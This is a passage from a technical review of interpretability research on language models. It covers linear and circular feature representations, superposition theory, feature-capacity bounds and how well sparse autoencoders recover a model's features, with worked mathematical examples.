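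Part of the reason is the number of dimensions. The cosine of two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√n. In Gemma-2B, n is 2,048, so the typical deviation is about 0.02. The inner product also contributes, because using the inverse covariance amounts to "whitening" the output vectors. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions, which pushes them toward right angles.

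Once the vectors are at right angles, the hierarchical prediction holds for any categories at all. Take a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and a alone to be a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If the average of its members represents each category, then

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

just as the theory predicts for "animal" and "mammal", though the categories mean nothing.

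A retest from November 2026 gives further evidence against the hierarchical prediction. The predicted geometry, already found for nonsense categories, did not appear for real ones. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applies the 2025 method to activations rather than output vectors, for 120 pairs of mathematical concepts in which one falls under the other. The prediction requires a cosine of 0 between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. The measured values are −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 when an unrelated concept replaces the parent. The cosine would be −0.71 if the parent's and child's vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, so a concept and its parent look almost like two unrelated concepts.

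However, the objection does not apply to the parallel word pairs. If random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, it is harder to explain by chance why dozens of difference vectors point roughly the same way. The comparison with 100,000 random pairs used the same whitened geometry, and the random pairs did not line up. The objection also does not affect the steering results, which concern the model's probabilities rather than angles.

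### Why training might produce shared directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look for the source of these parallels in training. They study a simplified language built from concepts with two values, such as royal or non-royal and male or female. Each combination of values has its own token. A context determines some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The model learns a vector for each context and each token, and softmax turns their dot products into probabilities.

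Suppose the trained model assigns the same log-odds of female over male in every context that leaves gender open, for royal and non-royal words alike. Then, by the softmax equation, u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man) have the same dot product with the vector of every such context. The two differences are therefore equal except for components perpendicular to all these context vectors. The condition holds when the concepts are statistically independent in the training data. Real text violates it because the odds that a person is female differ between a sentence about a nurse and one about a general.

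Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second argument, which does not need equal odds. Some contexts determine gender, and after "Her Majesty the" the probability of "king" should be practically zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, keeps lengthening the vectors to push the probability lower. Earlier work on classifiers showed that in this situation a vector's direction converges to the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. The "male" and "female" contexts are the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", so the difference vectors of the two pairs converge to the same direction, and the cosine between them approaches 1.

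The theorem covers a small part of training. It assumes a single concept, only the two contexts that determine just that concept, fixed context vectors, a simplified error function, and a limit of infinitely many steps. A second version also trains the context vectors. In that version, the difference between the two context vectors aligns with the word differences, provided that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. Jiang and colleagues argue that the same tendency exists in full training, and their simulations support this. With three to seven concepts, random dependencies between the concepts, and the ordinary error function, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was 0.97 or higher.

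In LLaMA-2, the average change in the final activation between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with the French–Spanish word direction and related directions than with unrelated ones, as the theory predicts. The effect was weaker, though, with cosines well below those in the simulations.

The simulations also produced vectors for different concepts that were nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. A bias toward perpendicular vectors could explain why plain cosines often work fairly well in practice, even though the outputs do not determine them. Jiang and colleagues found the same near-right angles in LLaMA-2, but there, at least, random vectors would also be nearly perpendicular.

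### All models or none

Training the same architecture twice gives different internal numbers, so a direction found in one model might be specific to that training run. Marconato and colleagues ask when a linear property of one model must also hold in every other model that assigns the same probabilities to the next word.

The simplest case is two models whose activations, h and k, have the same number of dimensions, d. Pick a reference word y₀ and write u and t for the two sets of output vectors. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every text and every word y,

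h · (u(y) − u(y₀)) = k · (t(y) − t(y₀))

If the differences u(y) − u(y₀) for d words are linearly independent, they give d linear equations, enough to solve for h. The solution is a fixed matrix times k. If the activations also span the whole space, the matrix is invertible. An invertible matrix keeps lines straight and parallel lines parallel, so either both models have a given linear property or neither does. It need not preserve angles, which is also why cosines depend on the choice of coordinates.

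When the output vectors do not span the space, some components of the activation never affect the output, and two models with identical probabilities can differ arbitrarily in those components. Marconato and colleagues prove a version for this case, which also allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. It guarantees "all or none" only for properties that lie within the components that affect the output. Their main example is a question added to the end of a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" If adding the question always applies the same matrix and added vector to the relevant part of the activation, then a linear probe can read the answer from the original text's activation in that model and in every equivalent one.

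The theorem requires the two models to share a vocabulary and to assign exactly the same probabilities to every possible text. Two separately trained models would do so if both matched the true distribution of text perfectly, but a model with a fixed number of dimensions may be unable to match it. Softmax also gives every string of words some probability, so a model that uses it can't exactly match a distribution in which many strings never occur. The theorem therefore applies to idealized models, and it doesn't establish how far the result extends to models that only nearly agree.

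Even for ideal models, the theorem explains only why a linear property would be widespread once it existed. Marconato and colleagues leave the question of why it exists to future work. They also note that published plots show parallel differences in the full space of activations, while the theorem guarantees them only within the components that affect the output. Something else, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, must be favoring models in which the remaining components are small.

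### The gap between the last layer and the middle

All the theorems about king and queen concern the last activation, just before softmax. Park and colleagues say they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where most interpretability researchers work. According to Lee and colleagues, probes and steering vectors for sentiment, toxicity and political perspective work best in the middle layers and become less effective toward the end. In a broad comparison that included hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, the best results came from layer 15 of a 28-layer model. By contrast, most of the clearly non-linear representations in Lee and colleagues' survey come from the last layer.

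The softmax argument fails in the middle of the network because the layers that follow are non-linear. Adding a small vector v to a middle activation h changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by approximately v · G(h), where G(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest. At the last layer the gradient is u(queen) − u(king) for every text. In the middle it can differ between texts, so the same vector might have a strong effect in one sentence and none in another. None of these theorems predict that a single vector will have a similar effect across many texts. When one does, it is because of how the later layers behave. Lee and colleagues leave open the question of why linear representations are clearer in the middle of the network than at the end, where the theory applies.

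### Relations that are linear only when the data are frequent

The theorems also don't identify which concepts will be linear. The best available evidence on that point comes from relations between facts, such as the relation between a country and its capital. Here "linear" means that one matrix W and one vector b work for every country:

activation for the capital ≈ W × (activation for the country) + b

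Lee and colleagues summarize earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, which found that such a formula works well for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations. A model can therefore learn a relation well without representing it linearly.

Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared the quality of these formulas with the models' training data. Relations tended to be linear when their subjects and objects, such as "France" and "Paris", often occurred together there. The correlation was strong at every stage of training, so a model's overall ability does not explain it.

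Directions in image models are also more consistent for some concepts than for others, though nobody has linked this to frequency. In tests by Sonthalia and colleagues, the direction from "ancient" to "modern" carried over from one kind of image to another in 82 percent of comparisons, against 18 percent for the direction from "dry" to "wet". Directions carried over more often in models trained on images with captions than in models trained on category labels. Captions may help because they use the same word for things that look nothing alike, such as the digit 3 and three raised fingers.

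The co-occurrence result comes closer to a prediction than the theorems do, because one could count words in a training set and forecast which relations will be linear. But it is still only a correlation. Merullo and colleagues propose adjusting training data so that chosen terms reach a given frequency. They want better control of models, but the same experiment would also test whether frequency causes the linear structure.

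## Days of the week in a circle: features that are not single directions

The theorems about "king" and "queen" concern concepts with two values. The day of the week has seven values in a repeating order, and several language models arrange them in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) presented these circles as evidence against the claim that every feature lies along a single line.

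### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Two perpendicular directions can describe every point on a circle, but almost every point needs both. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each direction it uses, so it tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, each close to its neighbors. They therefore grouped the directions by cosine similarity and plotted only the part of each activation that one group accounts for. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they found one group for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. In the open model Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

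A two-dimensional plot can also show two unrelated features side by side, so they defined when a feature with several dimensions is irreducible. Rotate and shift the feature's coordinates in any way, then split them into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice meets one of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). The latitude and longitude of places in a text are roughly like this.
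- The parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A circle meets neither condition. Fixing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, and both coordinates are non-zero almost everywhere. Real activations satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how far each was from meeting them. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups, and they did not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

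### Three days after Friday

Seven evenly spaced points on a circle are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is at 205.7. Moving three days ahead means rotating by 154.3 degrees, which takes Friday to 360 degrees, the position of Monday. The same rotation works for every starting day, and it is a linear operation. For an angle θ, it turns the point (x, y) into

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

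No linear rule can move every day of the week to the next one along a single line. Suppose each day has a position p on the line and the rule is p → sp + c. Applying the rule seven times must return each day to its starting point. It also multiplies the distance between any two days by s⁷, so s⁷ = 1 and s = 1. Seven applications then shift each day by 7c, which must be 0, so c = 0 and no day moves. Reading the circle along one direction fails too. Along the direction that points at Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62, so we cannot distinguish them.

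The proof rules out only linear rules. A network could instead place the days on a line from 0 to 6, add 3 to Friday's 4, and use its non-linear neurons to subtract 7 from any result above 6. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a model rotates a circle.

### Whether models use the circle

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven intervals. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered 8, about what guessing would give, although it represents the days in a circle. On the same task with months, Llama answered 143 of 144 correctly.

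To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, the researchers fitted a probe that maps the activation on the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved that point to the position of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit (the score that softmax converts into a probability) of the answer that fitted the new day was on average 2.58 higher than that of the original answer, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer. The plane that the sparse autoencoder had found gave a slightly smaller difference, 2.01, but it transferred better to layer 6, where it gave 2.32 and the probe fitted at layer 8 had practically no effect.

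These interventions show that later layers use the circle to identify which day the prompt mentions. They do not show that the model computes the answer by rotating the circle, and a later experiment suggests that one model does not. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model has a circle of months at the word "August". But it combines the month and the interval at the last token of the prompt in layer 18, and no circle is reliably detectable at that token until layers 22 to 25.

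At layer 18 the model appears to add ordinary numbers. August is month 8, so six months after August is 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction tended to produce "14". In this layer's MLP, 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of the total, do most of this addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 percent.

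Later work also casts doubt on whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it toward Tuesday, as if positions on the circle represented time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

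*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that movement along the fitted curve closely matches changes in the model's output. Gupta and colleagues found such smooth changes only when they edited a layer close to the output. When they edited layer 2, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, so this result may not carry over to a continuous quantity such as color. But it does weaken the statistical case for irreducibility, because a narrow band through two of seven tight clusters contains two-sevenths of the data, more than any band of that width would contain if the data were spread evenly around the circle.

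### Numbers on a helix

The addition in Llama 3.1 uses circles of its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models. They described the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times nine values: a itself, plus

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and here four circles share one line. The circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit, with 36 degrees per unit. For 27 + 15, the angles are 252 and 180 degrees, which add up to 432. That is the same position as 72 degrees, which stands for 2, the last digit of 42.

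To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with one wrong number, inserted the activation that the formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most, and 3.09 for a polynomial in a. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's success is not due merely to its flexibility. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions (5.16 against 6.65), so the activations probably contain structure that the formula misses. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into a third. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

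### A curve that counts characters

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model must judge when the next word will no longer fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this. A linear probe accounts for 98.5 percent of the variance in the number of characters so far in the line (R² = 0.985). The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and capturing 95 percent of their variation takes six dimensions. The probe works because some weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily with the count, but it doesn't measure the rest of the curve's shape.

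Removing these six dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

They give two reasons why a straight line would not be enough. First, with 150 counts on a straight line, either the steps become too small to tell apart or the vectors for high counts become very long. Second, an attention head has to compare the count i with the line width k. If both lay on straight lines, their dot product in the head would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak where the two are nearly equal. On curves, the head can rotate one set of vectors so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine between matching vectors is at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but inside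 the head it is close to 1 for the shifted pairs, so the head responds just before the line of text is full.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its existence. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits an idealized helix to a language model's representations of character counts, with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but only 0.18 when the range extends to 300. Further training that pulled the activations toward the helix raised the R² for the shorter range to 0.93, and the model then placed line breaks with an average error of 7.3 characters. Training directly on the task gave a smaller average error, 4.6 characters, even though the activations fit the helix less closely, with an R² of 0.73.

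### Onion codes

The most serious counterexample comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens from a set of 30. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and keep a single running vector. The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. This was true of networks with 512 or more units, but those with 48 or 64 units used the size of a vector to encode position.

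For example, let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and let the network multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. It stores the sequence A, B, A as

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest component is A, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0). The remainder is (0.01, 0.1), where B is largest, so the network outputs B next, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. A and B each have their own direction, but "A in first position" and "A in third position" have the same direction.

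They tested the account by editing the stored vector so that one token in the output should change. These are the percentages of successful edits:

| Assumed code | 64 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighboring tokens | 1 | 100 |
| Onion | 87 | 94 |

The onion edits also work in the large network, where each position does have a subspace, so their success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The failure of the linear edits in the small network is better evidence, because the same search for subspaces succeeded in equally small networks that did not receive their own output as input and therefore could not peel. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers might also learn onion codes, since they too have to fit many features into limited space, but did not test this.

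### How text could produce a circle

Two explanations connect the shape of a representation to the data. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that for nearby values of a feature, such as the years 1950 and 1951, the cosine between their activations falls as the distance between the values grows. The paper proves that if this hypothesis holds, the shortest path along the curve of activations has the same length as the shortest path between the values, apart from the choice of unit. Researchers could then recover distances in time from distances along the curve, even if the curve bends so much that straight-line distances are misleading. But the theorem applies to continuous paths, and if Gupta and colleagues are right about the weekdays, there is no such path between Monday and Tuesday.

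Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. January and March, for example, co-occur about as often as June and August. They proved that this symmetry determines the geometry of the vectors that word embedding models learn from such co-occurrences.

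The weekdays show why a circle results. Let c(k) be the strength of the association between days that are k apart, and put these numbers in a 7-by-7 table. Multiplying the table by a wave that goes once around the week gives the same wave back, rescaled:

Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(2πj/7) = λ cos(2πi/7)

The factor λ is the sum of c(k) cos(2πk/7) over all seven intervals, and the sine wave has the same λ. A model with few dimensions does best by keeping the patterns with the largest factors, which are typically the slowest waves if nearby days have the strongest associations. Day j then has the coordinates cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7), which place it on a circle.

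Faster waves would add ripples to the circle, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* finds that the months rise and fall in a third dimension as one goes around it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. It derives that the representations of objects in the night sky form a sphere, which matches what researchers had found in large language models.

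This account comes closest so far to predicting a shape in advance, because one can measure the symmetry in a text without opening the model. Karkada and colleagues also tested it by removing every sentence that mentions two months, and the circle remained. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also governs how months co-occur with other words. However, the proofs concern word embeddings, and the match with large language models is empirical. The statistics also don't determine what a model does with a shape, since GPT-2 has a circle that it doesn't use.

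### Binding fillers to roles

A different proposal concerns how several pieces of information combine in one vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a plain sum of the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 is the same in any order. Giving every combination of number and position its own direction would solve this, but it would hide what the combinations share, as separate Othello probes for each square do. They revive an idea of Smolensky's, the tensor product representation. It has one set of vectors f for contents, called fillers, and another set r for positions, called roles:

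h = f₂ ⊗ r₁ₛₜ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ₙ𝒹 + f₇ ⊗ r₃ᵣ𝒹

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The model's activation is then a linear transformation of h plus a constant. The analogies of the previous section follow from this formula. Changing the second number from 1 to 5 adds (f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂ₙ𝒹 to h, whatever the other numbers are, because the other terms stay the same. A linear probe can recover the filler for each role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

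Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and it accounted for 94 percent of the variance on average. When they replaced a network's stored vector with the formula's version, the network produced the correct output 99.97 percent of the time. On sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula accounted for over 60 percent of the variance in three large language models and over 90 percent in models built to produce sentence embeddings. The researchers chose inputs with a fixed structure and supplied the fillers and roles themselves, so the result does not show that the formula could be used to discover the structure of ordinary text.

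The framework also explains why linear probes fail on onion codes. In the example above, the roles are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Each is a multiple of the others, so the condition for linear recovery is not met. The framework does not explain circles, because it does not specify what shape the fillers form.

### Whether a circle counts as linear

Lee and colleagues, in their survey, list circles, helices and onion codes together as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues draw a distinction. Their circles are linear in that each lies in a flat subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace is not a line. They propose to keep the sum in the original hypothesis but to let each feature have several dimensions:

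activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here each f is a short list of numbers (two for a circle), and each matrix V maps its list into a subspace nearly at right angles to the subspaces of the others.

If the hypothesis said only that features lie in linear subspaces, it would be trivially true, since any set of activations lies in some subspace, even if that is the whole space. Its defenders answer that one-dimensionality was never the main claim. According to Csordás and colleagues, Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in 2024 that what matters is that features are directions. On this view, the hypothesis is that features add and scale, and the length of a feature's vector gives its intensity. Gurnee and colleagues, who include Olah, therefore describe a curved feature as the curve together with all its scaled copies, shrinking toward the origin. Engels and colleagues found such an intensity in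 their data, where the circles vary in radius and form something like a cone.

Both claims can be tested, and some of Gupta and colleagues' measurements bear on them, although they were studying continuity. In ordinary text, the surrounding words mostly shift all seven days together and leave their arrangement intact. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter of each day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, as expected if the effects of context and day add. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation stayed near one day's spoke but moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the center, much as it would if the feature's intensity were weaker.

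Onion codes fail the test of scaling. Their vectors add, but a vector's length encodes the token's position, so halving the vector does not make the token half as present. The revised hypothesis is therefore false for the small networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, which also shows that it makes a claim that can be false. Olah had written that if representations are not linear in this sense, "it's back to the drawing board".

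The revision still gives up some predictive power. The one-dimensional version implied that a line could represent any feature, whereas the new one allows any number of dimensions and any shape within them. The definition of irreducibility limits this somewhat, since it prevents researchers from counting unrelated features as one. But as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, the definition uses only the statistics of the activations, not their effect on the output. Llama 3.1's circle of months could meet the definition even though the model does its calendar arithmetic elsewhere.

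## Superposition, and the sparse autoencoders built on it

Researchers used probes and concept directions for years before anyone proved a theorem about them, but with sparse autoencoders the theory came first. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed a theory of how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. It implied that one could recover the features by learning a long list of directions from recorded activations, as sparse autoencoders do. The mathematics of learning such lists was older, but the theory gave a reason to expect the directions to be the model's own features. How well sparse autoencoders perform is therefore evidence about both the theory and the tool, and researchers disagree about which one the results count against.

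### A network with more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues made up the features themselves, so they knew exactly what each network had to store. An input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with fewer than n dimensions and then tries to restore it:

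h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

x′ᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The vector Wᵢ serves for both writing and reading feature i, and bᵢ is a bias. Training adjusts the vectors and biases to reduce the average, over many inputs, of

loss = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where the researchers choose each Iᵢ to set how important feature i is.

If two of the vectors are not at right angles, each feature disturbs the reading of the other, an effect called interference. ReLU removes some of this interference. When an active feature pushes the reading of an absent one below zero, ReLU sets it to 0, the correct value. A negative bias lets ReLU remove small positive disturbances too. Without ReLU, a network gains nothing from storing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps only the most important ones, up to that number.

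The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can give the dimension to the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it can store them in opposite directions, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, so that a positive h means the first feature and a negative h the second. This arrangement makes errors only when both features are active, because they then partly cancel. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S, the losses are

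second feature ignored: p/3 − p²/4

opposite directions: p²/3

Sharing the dimension gives the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, its loss is about nine times lower. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing lowers the loss only when p is below 0.16. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues observed the same jump in trained networks and call it a phase change.

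Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all five features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

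Networks can also compute with features in superposition. In one task, a network with 40 neurons had to output the absolute value of each input. This normally takes two neurons per feature, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x), so the network should handle 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, it handled more than 40. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. They also warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that the neat geometry is partly peculiar to their toy model.

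### The pentagon

The pentagon shows how sharing works and where it fails. Five features, A to E, have vectors of length 1 at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Because the vectors have length 1, the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for the other pairs. In this example, the network computes each feature's dot product with the activation and treats the feature as absent if the result is 0.31 or less.

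| Feature | Reading when only A is active | Reading when A and C are active |
|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B (72°) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C (144°) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D (216°) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E (288°) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When A is active alone, only A passes the cutoff, so the reading is correct. When A and C are active together, both fall below the cutoff, and B passes it despite being inactive. A different method of reading would not help, because the activation, (0.19, 0.59), is exactly 0.62 times the vector for B. When neighboring features such as A and B are active together, each reads 1.31, which is too high, but only the right features pass the cutoff.

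The scheme therefore depends on features rarely being active together. If each of the five is active 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, 33 percent of inputs contain exactly one active feature and 8 percent contain two or more. If each is active 1 percent of the time, 4.8 percent of inputs contain exactly one and 0.1 percent contain two or more, so collisions become rare even compared with inputs that contain a single active feature.

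Interference also affects the connections between layers. A neuron that reads A with the weights (1, 0) also has an effective weight of 0.31 on B and E, whether or not those connections serve a purpose. This would remain a problem even if we knew every feature's direction. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such weights a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behavior on one example to explaining it in general.

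### How many features fit

Spaces with thousands of dimensions have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng calculate how much room there is. They assume that a layer with d dimensions stores m features, that at most k of them are active on any input, and that the activation is exactly the sum of the active features' scaled directions. They call this linear representation.

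If the reader may use any method to recover the features, including a separate optimization for each activation, results from 2006 on compressed sensing (the reconstruction of sparse signals from few measurements) show that it is enough for d to be on the order of

k log(m/k)

A neuron can't run an optimization. Under linear accessibility, the reader gets one dot product per feature, and every reading must be within a fixed error ε of the true strength. Garg and colleagues prove that d on the order of

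k² log m

is then enough, and that, when m is large compared with k, d must be at least on the order of

(k²/log k) × log(m/k)

The constants omitted from the last two expressions depend on ε. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear reader, as in the pentagon, does not lower the order of the number of dimensions needed.

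The proof that k² log m dimensions suffice is short. If the number of dimensions d is large enough, one can choose m random directions whose pairwise dot products are all smaller than ε/k. At most k features interfere at once, so their total effect is less than ε. For fixed k and ε, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d.

However, the exponential growth can begin only once the number of dimensions is large. For a million features with 20 active at once and an error below 0.5, the calculation in the proof requires about 88,000 dimensions. Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has 2,304. The guarantee requires so many dimensions because it covers even the worst combination of 20 features. In 2,304 dimensions, 19 other active features with random directions would typically change the reading of a feature by only about 0.09.

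These theorems show that a model has room for superposition if its features are sparse and add up exactly. Garg and colleagues did not test whether any real model has such features. They also point out that no layer can extract exponentially many features one by one, because each layer has a limited number of neurons and each neuron can apply only one linear reader.

### From the theory to the tool

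Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition. This was easy in their toy networks, but they expected it to make real models perform much worse. The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and recover the feature directions afterward. They hoped for a complete list of a model's features so that one could check claims about all of them, for example that no feature related to deception takes part in a certain kind of computation.

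The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circles. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths z, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is called a latent, and each column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

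The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes large strengths, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths, where k might be 32 or 64.

Most of these parts depend on some piece of the theory. The decoder adds scaled directions, so it relies on linear representation. There are far more latents than activation dimensions (73,728 versus 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, for instance), which makes sense only if the model uses superposition. The penalty relies on few features being active at once. The encoder reads each latent with one dot product and a cutoff, so it relies on something close to linear accessibility, which compressed sensing theory does not require.

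The loss depends on how well the list reconstructs the activation, but not on what the later layers do with that activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the fundamental premise as the ‌idea that training for both reconstruction and sparsity will align the learned directions with the model's true features. The pentagon shows one way this can fail. An autoencoder with the five correct directions can describe the activation (0.19, 0.59) as A and C with strength 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ, or as B with strength 0.62, at a penalty of 0.62λ. The second description has the lower penalty, even if A and C were the active features.

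The first results were encouraging. Korznikov and colleagues recount that early autoencoders on small transformers found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and that researchers soon trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. But an autoencoder returns a list of directions for any set of activations, whether or not the theory is true of them, so later work has concentrated on testing the directions.

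### Reconstruction and recovery

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 if ĥ always equals h and 0 if the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B with 160 latents active at a time and reached 0.85. We can't tell from the score alone whether the other 15 percent of the variance is noise, rare features that the list lacks, or structure that no sparse sum of directions can capture.

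A high score also doesn't guarantee that the directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial 100-dimensional activations, built from 3,200 known feature directions with about 20 active at a time. They gave each design the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 percent of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, found a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

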